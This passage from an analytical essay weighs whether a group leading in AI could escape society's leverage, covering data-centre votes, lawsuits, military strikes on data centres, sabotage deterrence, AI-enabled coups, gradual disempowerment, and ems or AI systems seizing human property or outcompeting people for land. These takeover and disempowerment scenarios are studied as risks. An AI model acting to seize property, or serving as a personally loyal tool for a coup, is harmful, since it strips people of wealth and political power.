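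Followers had time to do this because the leader grew slowly. In an economy growing at 2% a year, roughly Britain's rate in the nineteenth century, a country 20 years behind has two-thirds of the leader's output. If output doubled every year, it would have about a millionth of the leader's output. Britain also had only about 2% of the world's people, and its machines needed people to run them, so its peak share of world output is a poor guide to the share a country could reach if it could manufacture its workers.

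### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, the Americans had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. They had only about ten bombs in 1946 but around 200 by 1949. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin for almost 11 months.

Sandberg used nuclear weapons as an example of a technology that looked dominant but wasn't. The United States failed to meet at least two of his conditions. It could not tell how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The United States was also unwilling to start a war to prevent a Soviet bomb.

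The Soviet scientists had help from spies, especially Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. Their first bomb closely copied an American design. But even without spies, the bombing of Hiroshima would have shown them that such a weapon could work. Whenever a leader in AI announces a new ability, followers get similar evidence that it is possible.

The comparison between atomic bombs and AI is weakest on how much a lead matters. A country can't use atomic bombs to design better ones, so having them first did not help the United States extend its lead. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling at its recent pace, a developer with a four-year lead would have agents that could complete tasks about 10,000 times as long as its rivals' could. American restraint is weak evidence about what another government, a company or an AI system would do with a monopoly,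 because a few people in one country chose it.

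## Could the rest of society withhold support or strike back?

Most people can refuse to help a leader in AI or try to stop it, even though they can't build a rival AI the way the Soviet Union built its own bomb after the American one. Benford expected "outraged humanity" to react this way, and in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* he called the point where the two sides met "the real working surface for change".

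What outsiders can achieve depends on their leverage, the power they have because they can withhold or destroy something the group needs. It comes in several forms:

- Voters and officials can refuse a building permit or limit how much electricity a site may draw.
- Courts can order a company to stop, sometimes within weeks. They can also protect its permits from voters.
- Governments can tax it. A 6% sales tax on $30 billion of computers would cost $1.8 billion, more than three years of cheap electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre.
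- Workers can strike. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of 62% over six years.
- A supplier can refuse to sell a part that nobody else makes, such as ASML's lithography machines, or its government can forbid the sale.
- States, armed groups and individuals can damage equipment or threaten to.

Most of these measures require many people to act together. If only one town turns away a data centre, the developer may simply build it in the next town, which then gets the tax revenue.

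### Votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, initiated more than half of the measures. Most commonly, the measures limited electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts, and some pauses last only 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six outright bans. Capital B's article exaggerates in describing all the successful measures as bans or complete halts.

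People complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land, so envy seems to have had little to do with these votes. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that 75% of Americans in an August poll opposed a data centre near their home, although opinion had been about evenly split a year earlier. As with Benford's group "beyond view", people can be angry about a building without knowing what goes on inside it. Because a company can pay the bills, anger about them should also be easier to settle than envy.

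A vote doesn't always stop construction. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but builders started work weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

Opponents have stopped many other projects, though trackers disagree about how many. Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed (figures reported in PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*, 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026). Heatmap Pro counts investment that developers cancelled after sustained opposition. Relae counts projects that ended in a formal denial, a zoning ban or the developer's withdrawal (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

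| Period | Tracker | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | no count | $130 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro counts at least $260 billion of cancelled data centre projects in the first nine months of 2026. That is large even compared with the roughly $1 trillion that Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) expects developers to spend on data centres they began building in 2026. But many of the cancelled projects might never have opened anyway, since Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that only 121 of the 300 GW that developers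 have announced for 2027 to 2030 will open in that period.

Cleanview's satellite images show little sign that opposition has stopped the boom. Developers began building 8.4 GW of new capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter, but October was the second-biggest month on record. They had 58 GW under construction, compared with 65 GW already operating.

The election brought in governors who have promised pauses, but Rystad expects little delay from them. A new pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the capacity in its forecast. Slow construction will cause much more delay, pushing nearly a third of the capacity expected in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

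Local opposition may even help the companies that are already ahead. Uptime Institute (2026) found that cancellations usually come before anyone has invested in buildings or equipment. State law often protects approved projects, and new limits make existing data centres more valuable by limiting competition, according to National Law Review. From January 2027, Virginia will also require data centres to commit to 14-year electricity contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security. For a one-gigawatt site, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 3% to 4% of the cost of building it. A leading company can probably find that money, but a small rival may not be able to.

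### Lawsuits and social shear

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other American nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal. A victory would have a much broader effect than a zoning vote, because it would stop research at several leading companies at once. But it would not bind their Chinese competitors, and the companies could appeal.

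Elections and courts are also slow compared with AI progress. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold in the two years between congressional elections and about 1,000-fold during a three-year lawsuit.

Hal Finney's idea of "social shear" describes this kind of mismatch, in which some people push ahead while others hang back. In engineering, shear makes neighbouring layers of a material slide past each other. Finney (1998) added that the strain "often resolves itself catastrophically". In an earthquake, for example, the rocks on either side of a fault may stay locked together for a century while strain builds up, then slip within seconds. If society behaves like this, a long period of weak resistance is little help in predicting what will follow.

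Public opinion turned against data centres within a single year, which fits Finney's warning fairly well. But elections let people force small changes before the strain becomes extreme, and in November voters mostly chose limits and pauses. A sudden break seems more likely where people decide that voting makes no difference, as residents of Saline might.

### Attacks on data centres

Several governments attacked data centres in 2026. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026). Amazon said in September that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

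On September 23, a Russian attack damaged a data centre in Kyiv. Between October 8 and 18, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex, one owned by the social network VK, and one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. A pro-war Russian blogger said that both sides had informally treated data centres as off limits until then, according to Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). If so, that restraint lasted more than four and a half years of war, and Ukraine retaliated 15 days after the Kyiv attack.

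Ukraine hit data centers that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American chips are hard for Russia to replace. Copies protected much of the software. Yandex said it restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other sites, but experts thought rebuilding could take months or years, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026).

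Protesters have done far less damage. Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons full of a corrosive mixture onto a building site in Amsterdam, hoping to weaken the foundations of a data centre. The builder said the foundations were unharmed and work was on schedule, according to Channel 24's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*.

These cases show that data centres are easy for an army to find and hard to move. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a race for AI, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine were fighting wars with other causes.

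### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang included the threat of such attacks in their proposed strategy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or failed, because it might dominate them or lose control of what it had made. They expected the rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished, starting with covert interference and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. They argued that this threat would deter any state from making an all-out bid for dominance.

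They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought the leading powers were already in this position. To keep a crisis under control, they wanted states to make clear how they would escalate and to build large data centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens revenge after an attack, while this strategy requires a state to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the analogy in 2025 and doubted that sabotage would produce a stable balance. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold added that a state might not see the decisive advance coming. It could be a better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre, and satellite photographs would show nothing unusual. Even a successful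 attack might only delay a project that had copies of its software elsewhere, so the attacker might have to strike again and risk war each time.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states could learn a good deal about their rivals' projects by spying, since AI companies are not very secure. They also argued that a red line can deter without being exact, and proposed a fairly recognisable one, the point at which AI improves itself with hardly any people involved. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already compared deterrence with three alternatives (leaving developers alone, a voluntary pause, and a race by one country to gain a monopoly) and found each more dangerous.

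The reply about spying is convincing for today's AI companies but less so for a future project with few human staff. The red line is also hard to place, because AI takes over research gradually. Two governments could disagree by a year about when a company crossed it.

Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that whether a state attacks depends on what its leaders believe about a rival's AI, which may be far from the truth. Suppose a government thinks that losing the race would be 20 times as bad as the war an attack would start, and that attacking would halve its chance of losing. It gains by attacking only if it thinks its chance of losing without an attack is above 10%. An intelligence report that raised this estimate from 5% to 20% could therefore lead it to start a war, even if the report was wrong.

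Mueller suggests that a state can discourage such an attack by protecting or hiding its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or offering its rivals something, such as shared technology. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also notes that China might prefer not to attack, and instead let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to put the technology to better use.

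In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that states have less reason to panic than these scenarios suggest. He doubts that AGI could make a country confident of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. The rival can hide its weapons, move them and add decoys, and nobody can test such an attack in advance. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a bomb can arrive by ship. If he is right, nuclear powers could survive falling behind in AI without sabotaging their rivals.

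### States that no longer need their people

Nuclear weapons protect the states that have them from one another, but not citizens from their own government. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their people partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. If machines created the wealth and did the fighting, that need would disappear. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate," with rulers who can ignore their people, as some rulers with oil wells already can.

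Workers and officials have sometimes used this dependence to defeat a seizure of power. When right-wing soldiers took Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, about 12 million Germans went on strike and many civil servants refused to cooperate. The coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader would need few people's cooperation if personally loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials.

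People could lose their influence without anyone planning a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces people in each, that dependence weakens, and a loss of influence in one area can speed up losses in the others. For example, companies that employed few people could use their profits to lobby for laws that suited AI, and voters without wages would have less money to oppose those laws.

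This argument may exaggerate how directly democracy depends on a government's need for its people. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained democracies. Laws, habits and elections can outlast the conditions that produced them. But both countries still needed volunteers for their armies and taxes from nearly everyone who worked, so neither case shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

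Oil-rich states come closer to such a test. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for repression. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, instead of comparing one country with another, and found no sign that oil made governments more authoritarian.

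Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only after about 1980. They attributed this to the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the profits. If that explanation is right, the political effect of automation will depend a great deal on who receives the income. Institutions matter too. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

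Even a government rich in oil depends on the people who pump it. In late 1978, striking workers cut Iran's oil production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped bring down the Shah within months. A fully automated oilfield would have no workers to strike, so the history of oil states may understate how much power people could lose to automation.

### Paying for support, or persuading people

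A group that still depended on people could try to buy their goodwill. Uptime Institute cites a Politico poll in which support for a new local data centre halved if the centre would add $10 to monthly energy bills. Paying $10 a month to a million households would cost $120 million a year, less than a quarter of the electricity bill for a one-gigawatt site with cheap power. Companies have begun to make such offers. According to Tom's Hardware, the utility Entergy Louisiana says Meta's payments for one project will save the utility's other customers $20 billion over 20 years.

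So far, payments to communities and campaign spending have not won AI data centres many votes. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that voters backed restrictions even though President Trump had required the centres to pay an "energy dividend" to local communities. According to Capital B, the campaign group Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to one. The group has an interest in giving a high figure, but even a much smaller advantage would suggest that paid persuasion worked poorly.

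AI may persuade people better than advertisements do. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the AI was arguing for the truth, and the participants had nothing material to lose by agreeing.

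Fearon thinks it "fanciful" that AGI could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He expects more distrust and division. Division might help a group that is pulling ahead almost as much as persuasion would, because its opponents need to agree with one another before they can pass a ban.

Payments also last only as long as people can insist on them. Alaska has shared its oil wealth with residents every year since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans responded in 2018 by electing a governor who promised larger payments. People who depended on payments from an AI company or an automated government might have no similar way to respond.

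### Would owning capital protect people?

People who could no longer earn wages might live on the profits of companies they owned. Their income could grow even if their share of the economy shrank. Suppose people own everything at first, and each time the economy doubles, they receive 90% of the return on their share, while the rest goes to AI systems that own property. After ten doublings, people would be about 600 times as rich but own only 60% of the economy. If they received half of the return, they would be 58 times as rich and own less than 6%.

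Something like this happened to European landowners. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and great political power, but much of the growth came from factories and railways that other people owned. Many stayed rich while their influence faded. Buying shares in every company would help, but new companies often grow large before outsiders can invest in them. Small shareholders also have little say over managers, and would probably have even less over AI managers that worked too fast for them to follow.

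Most people have very little to invest. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, and billions of people elsewhere own less. For them, ownership would provide security only if governments gave them a stake.

Ownership is also a weaker kind of leverage than labour. Workers can withhold their labour themselves, but shareholders rely on someone else to enforce their legal claims. After the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, owning a Russian factory gave little protection because the government no longer recognised the title. Capital could make people comfortable in an automated economy if the laws stayed in force, but it would not protect them from whoever controlled the courts and the police.

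### Which leverage lasts

Some workers would gain leverage at first, because AI would still need people for physical work. A strike by electricians, miners or machinists could halt its expansion, though high wages might make them less inclined to strike. Their leverage would fall as robots became able to do each job. It could disappear before robots had replaced every worker if the group controlling the AI had enough spare robots or stockpiled parts to wait out a strike. Suppliers like ASML would keep their leverage until someone else could make what they sell.

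Permits, taxes and court orders could survive full automation because they depend on enforcement, which robots could carry out. A government with robot inspectors and police might find it easier to shut a data centre than governments do today, but its citizens would have less power over it. If a company supplied and ran the robots, the government might not be able to enforce anything against that company. Votes could therefore lose their effect even if elections continued.

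Nuclear weapons would probably still give countries leverage after workers and suppliers had lost theirs, if Fearon is right that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared country. But only nine countries have them, and they mainly deter invasion or destruction. A government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over its people's lost jobs.

People who expect to lose their leverage can try to trade it for lasting rights or ownership while they still have it. The American dockworkers used theirs to get higher pay and a new contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until September 2030. They will then have to bargain again, with whatever power they still have to shut down the ports.

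## Would people who took no part be left unaffected?

The dockworkers bargained because they expected automation to reach their ports. Benford thought most people would have no such reason to bargain, because a group that went beyond view "won't affect the bulk of humanity".

People who take no part in a technology may lack any of four things: use of it, a share of its gains, a say in its direction, and safety from its effects. An investor who never uses a computer can still grow rich from AI shares. The 23 crew members of the Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon No. 5 had no connection with the American hydrogen bomb programme, but fallout from a 1954 test made them all ill, and one died within months. Benford's claim holds only if people who don't use the technology, share in its gains or have a say in its direction remain safe from its effects.

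### Who uses AI and who builds it

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64, or about a billion people, used generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, pictures or code) in the second quarter of 2026. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports the estimate. The country figures below come from the same Microsoft data, as reported in Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

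| Place | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| France | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| Finland | 30.6% |
| Colombia | 25.9% |
| Brazil | 20.2% |
| Global North (mostly richer countries) | 28.8% |
| Global South (mostly poorer countries) | 16.2% |

Far fewer people build AI than use it. If 100,000 people worked on the most capable systems, which is probably a high guess, there would be about 10,000 users for each of them. The countries that build AI are not always the ones that use it most. The United States leads in AI development but ranked 21st in use, at 31.3%, in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

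The gap in AI use between the Global North and South widened from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6. But use has lately grown at about the same percentage rate in both, and the share of people using AI in the North has stayed around 1.8 times the share in the South since late 2025. At its latest pace, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level. In the South, 65.7% of people have internet access, compared with 90.1% in the North, according to THD's *L'IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage*. Among people online, about 23% in the South and 31% in the North used AI in the first quarter, so lack of access probably explains roughly half of the gap.

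In 1998 Vinge expected geography to matter less, and imagined a "third world" scattered through every country, perhaps block by block. National averages show that geography still matters a good deal, but not whether this scattering is happening.

These figures are uncertain. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the minimum of 90 minutes a month applies to all the activity Microsoft tracks, although Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) describes it as time spent with AI. Someone who tried a chatbot once might therefore count as a user. But the estimates leave out AI features inside other software, as Our World in Data also notes, and probably understate use in China.

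Using AI doesn't give people much say in how it develops. A Colombian student who gets homework help from a chatbot has no vote on what its developer builds next. In *The Great Divide*, a collection of expert essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Megan Peters argues that poorer countries bear a disproportionate share of AI's burdens and have no part in decisions about its future. Her point about decisions is easier to support, since most poorer countries have no leading AI developer to regulate.

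### Effects on people who don't use AI

Call centre workers can lose their jobs to AI without using it or having a say in whether their employer adopts it. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Klarna started hiring people for this work again in 2025, after its chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service.

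Electricity customers can pay for data centres they never use. Monitoring Analytics, the watchdog for the wholesale market serving 13 American states and Washington, D.C., estimated in 2025 that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's guaranteed generating capacity. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million residents, although businesses pay part of it. Data centres don't always raise bills, because a large new customer can help pay the fixed costs of a grid that has spare capacity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that American states with faster growth in demand had recently tended to see smaller price rises.

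Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have a bank account, medical records and private messages that depend on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it.

A discovery inside one company could affect the safety of billions of people who had no say in it. If an AI system finds a serious weakness in a widely used encryption method, for example, even people who avoid AI have to rely on banks and hospitals to replace vulnerable systems before an attacker finds the same weakness. Replacing those systems also can't protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already copied.

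### Indian textiles

Britain's mills affected women spinning cotton in Bengal in 1800 through the price of yarn, though these women were about as far from the mills as anyone could be from Benford's advanced group. Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about 25% to 3% between 1750 and 1880, while Britain's rose more than tenfold. He also estimated that India's manufacturing output per person fell by about 70%, which suggests that its share did not fall only because other countries grew. He had few reliable Indian records to work from.

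Historians disagree about the size of the loss. Amiya Kumar Bagchi (1976) compared a survey of Bihar from around 1810 with the 1901 census, and concluded that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen from 18.6% to 8.5%. Marika Vicziany (1979) replied that the early survey was too unreliable for such a comparison. Morris D. Morris (1963) had argued that demand for cloth grew and that cheap machine-made yarn helped Indian weavers to compete. Tirthankar Roy's later research supports part of this argument, since many handloom weavers survived into the twentieth century. The cheap yarn did not help hand spinners, most of them women working at home, because it competed with the yarn they sold.

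Scholars also disagree about the cause of India's deindustrialization. In *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (2008), David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson trace its first stage to the breakup of the Mughal Empire and to droughts. Food prices rose, which pushed up wages and made Indian cloth less competitive. They think cheap British factory goods became the main cause only after about 1810.

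Indians who bought cloth gained from lower prices, but Indians had very little say in the changes in the cloth trade. Britain had restricted imports of Indian cloth while it built up its own industry, and later, as India's ruler, it kept Indian duties on British cloth low. Many families who lost their income from textiles could fall back on farming. If machines could do nearly every job, people who lost their work would have fewer alternatives.

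### Separate niches

Nielsen's 1998 comment on Vinge gives Benford's claim better support than Benford did. Nielsen used the term "Dominant AI" for a system that takes control of every area where people care about being in charge, but he thought a "Limited AI" was also possible. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, and pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. Superintelligent machines might also occupy a niche that people don't use, and so have little reason to compete with people. Humans and bacteria, for example, live side by side even though both can claim to be the dominant species on Earth.

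Vinge found it plausible that people who took no part would be left unaffected. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck where people live. That possibility is a serious problem for Limited AI, because every digital mind will start out in a building on Earth, using the same grid as everyone else.

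Bacteria are also a poor model for people. They live almost everywhere, some can double their numbers in 20 minutes, and they thrive inside the species that might want to get rid of them. Large wild animals are more like people because they need a lot of land and breed slowly. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the total mass of mammals, while people and livestock make up the rest. People mostly had nothing against these animals but hunted them for food and turned their habitat into farms.

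### The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a separation in more detail. In his scenario, uploads, which Hanson calls ems (short for emulations), typically run a thousand times as fast as people. At that speed, they have to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays, so they crowd into a few hot, dense cities. People live elsewhere. They can no longer earn wages, so they live on their investments, much as retirees do now. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth grows quickly.

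The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) to Hanson calling these people marginal, arguing that the owners of the em economy would be in charge of it. He is right that they would be legally in charge, but ems would probably staff the courts and police that enforced the owners' claims.

Hanson's scenario needs several assumptions:

- Brain emulation arrives before other AI gets even halfway to human ability. By 2026 this looks wrong, since AI systems have proved famous theorems and nobody has emulated a human brain.
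- People own something before their wages disappear. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson advised making sure that everyone had assets or insurance, because the change might take only five years once it began.
- Ems leave those assets alone. Hanson thought they might be reluctant to seize them if they shared legal, financial and political systems with people and kept close social ties to them.
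- The em cities don't spread. Hanson said only that they would leave the rest of the Earth to people "at least for a while".

The first assumption affects the third, because an em remembers being human and may have living relatives. An AI system not copied from a person would have no such family ties, though its developers might train it to care about people.

Caplan also thought that ems' speed made them dangerous, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing people's property, the chance would be around 40% per calendar year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. Ems running at a thousand times human speed, with 25-year generations, would go through only 40, which would make the chance 18%. That is still very high, but it assumes that each generation decides afresh whether to seize people's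 property. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two.

Fast growth makes it unlikely that the cities would stay small. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A reader of Hanson's reply calculated that at this rate ems could surround the Sun with solar collectors in about two years.

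### Would machines respect property?

People who live on investments need AI systems to respect their property even when the systems could easily take it. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would have a selfish reason to do so if they owned property too. The other 49 American states could seize everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion, but this would make property everywhere less secure. Similarly, an AI system that helped to rob people would risk being robbed next. This argument doesn't assume that AI systems like people or need their labour.

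Guive accepts that his argument would fail if a single AI had all the power, or if AI systems could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property law. It would also be weaker if a powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly, outside human institutions. His closest historical example of such an arrival is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the inhabitants and removed most of the survivors. He thinks a gradual arrival, with people and AI working in the same organisations, would be much safer.

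American history is a problem for Guive's argument. The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s, despite its treaties with them. He points out that the seizure made other tribes less willing to negotiate and led to costly wars. But white Americans went on trusting their own property rights, and their economy grew rapidly. A society can apparently rob outsiders without alarming its own members if the two groups are easy to tell apart, and people would be very easy to tell from machines.

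In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) think current law makes conflict between people and AI systems more likely. They use game theory to argue that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They support property rights for AI systems, which would give the systems something to lose in a conflict. But those rights would also let AI systems bid against people for land.

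### Competition for land and energy

In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that a singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us." By "everyone" he meant every intelligent species, so this sentence doesn't show that every person would be affected. He based that conclusion on his claims that the final stage would be rapid and complete and would leave little of life as we know it. He had no evidence about other species, and when he suggested that the final stage might take a fraction of a second, he ignored the time needed to build anything.

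The argument from resources doesn't depend on such speed. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise warns that parallel human and AI economies on a finite planet may conflict unless the AI economy operates entirely in space.

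A calculation shows how soon this might matter. The world uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Suppose solar panels produce 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and weather.

| Doublings | Electricity use compared with today | Share of sunlight reaching Earth | Panel area (million km²) |
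|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.002% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.06% | 2.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.3% | 11 |
| 9 | 512 | 1% | 45 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 8% | 360 |

After seven doublings, the panels would cover an area larger than the Sahara. After nine, they would need nearly as much land as the world's farms and pastures, which cover about 48 million square kilometres. After twelve, they would need more than twice the Earth's land area, so most of them would have to float on the oceans. Shulman (2020), in *Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations*, estimates that solar power on Earth could supply a thousand times the energy that civilisation uses now, which would be about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

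Nine doublings of electricity use would take nine years if it doubled every year, or 13 if the first doubling took four years and the second two, as in Binder's model of the shift to an automated economy. At today's growth rate of 3% to 4% a year, they would take nearly two centuries. Competition on this scale would therefore come from an industrial explosion, and we can learn little about it from the data centres of 2026, which use less than 2% of the world's electricity.

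Nuclear power would need much less land but would add heat. After nine doublings, it would release at least 3.5 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, almost as much extra heating as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. People who lived far from any machine would still feel the change in climate. Moving the machines into space would avoid both problems, but it would first require building rockets and factories on Earth, and continuing to expand here might be cheaper.

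Competition for land would raise food prices long before solar panels covered every field. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which landowners give up farming because solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pay better, until most people starve. Solar power already pays better in many places. American developers commonly offer landowners around $1,000 an acre per year, while cropland rents for about $160. Farming continues because demand for electricity is limited.

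If that limit disappeared, food prices would rise until growing food paid as well as hosting panels. An acre of American maize yields about 180 bushels, so a rent of $1,000 an acre would add less than $5 to the price of a bushel. Someone who lived mainly on grain would need about ten bushels a year, so they would pay roughly $50 more. But if rents rose to 100 times their present level, the extra cost would be nearly $900 a year, which a rich investor would hardly notice but which is most of the income of a person living on $3 a day.

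Cheaper manufactured goods wouldn't necessarily make up for more expensive land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automation makes some goods very cheap while other resources stay scarce. The price of the scarce resources rises only if people spend less in total on the automated goods. Suppose a community spends $60 of every $100 on goods and $40 on land. If goods become ten times cheaper and people buy five times as many, they spend only $30 on goods, and spending the other $70 on land raises its price by 75%. If they buy 12 times as many goods, they spend $72 on them, and land gets cheaper. When land prices rise, landowners gain and tenants lose, whether or not they use AI.

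The tenants may not be able to rely on wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that land and energy will probably become the main limits on production in the long run, and that pay could then fall below what a person needs to survive. Yet in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because they will have income from investments and other sources. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the hopeful conclusion. Both forecasts could be right, but people whose wages fell that far would be better off only if they owned investments or received support from someone who did.
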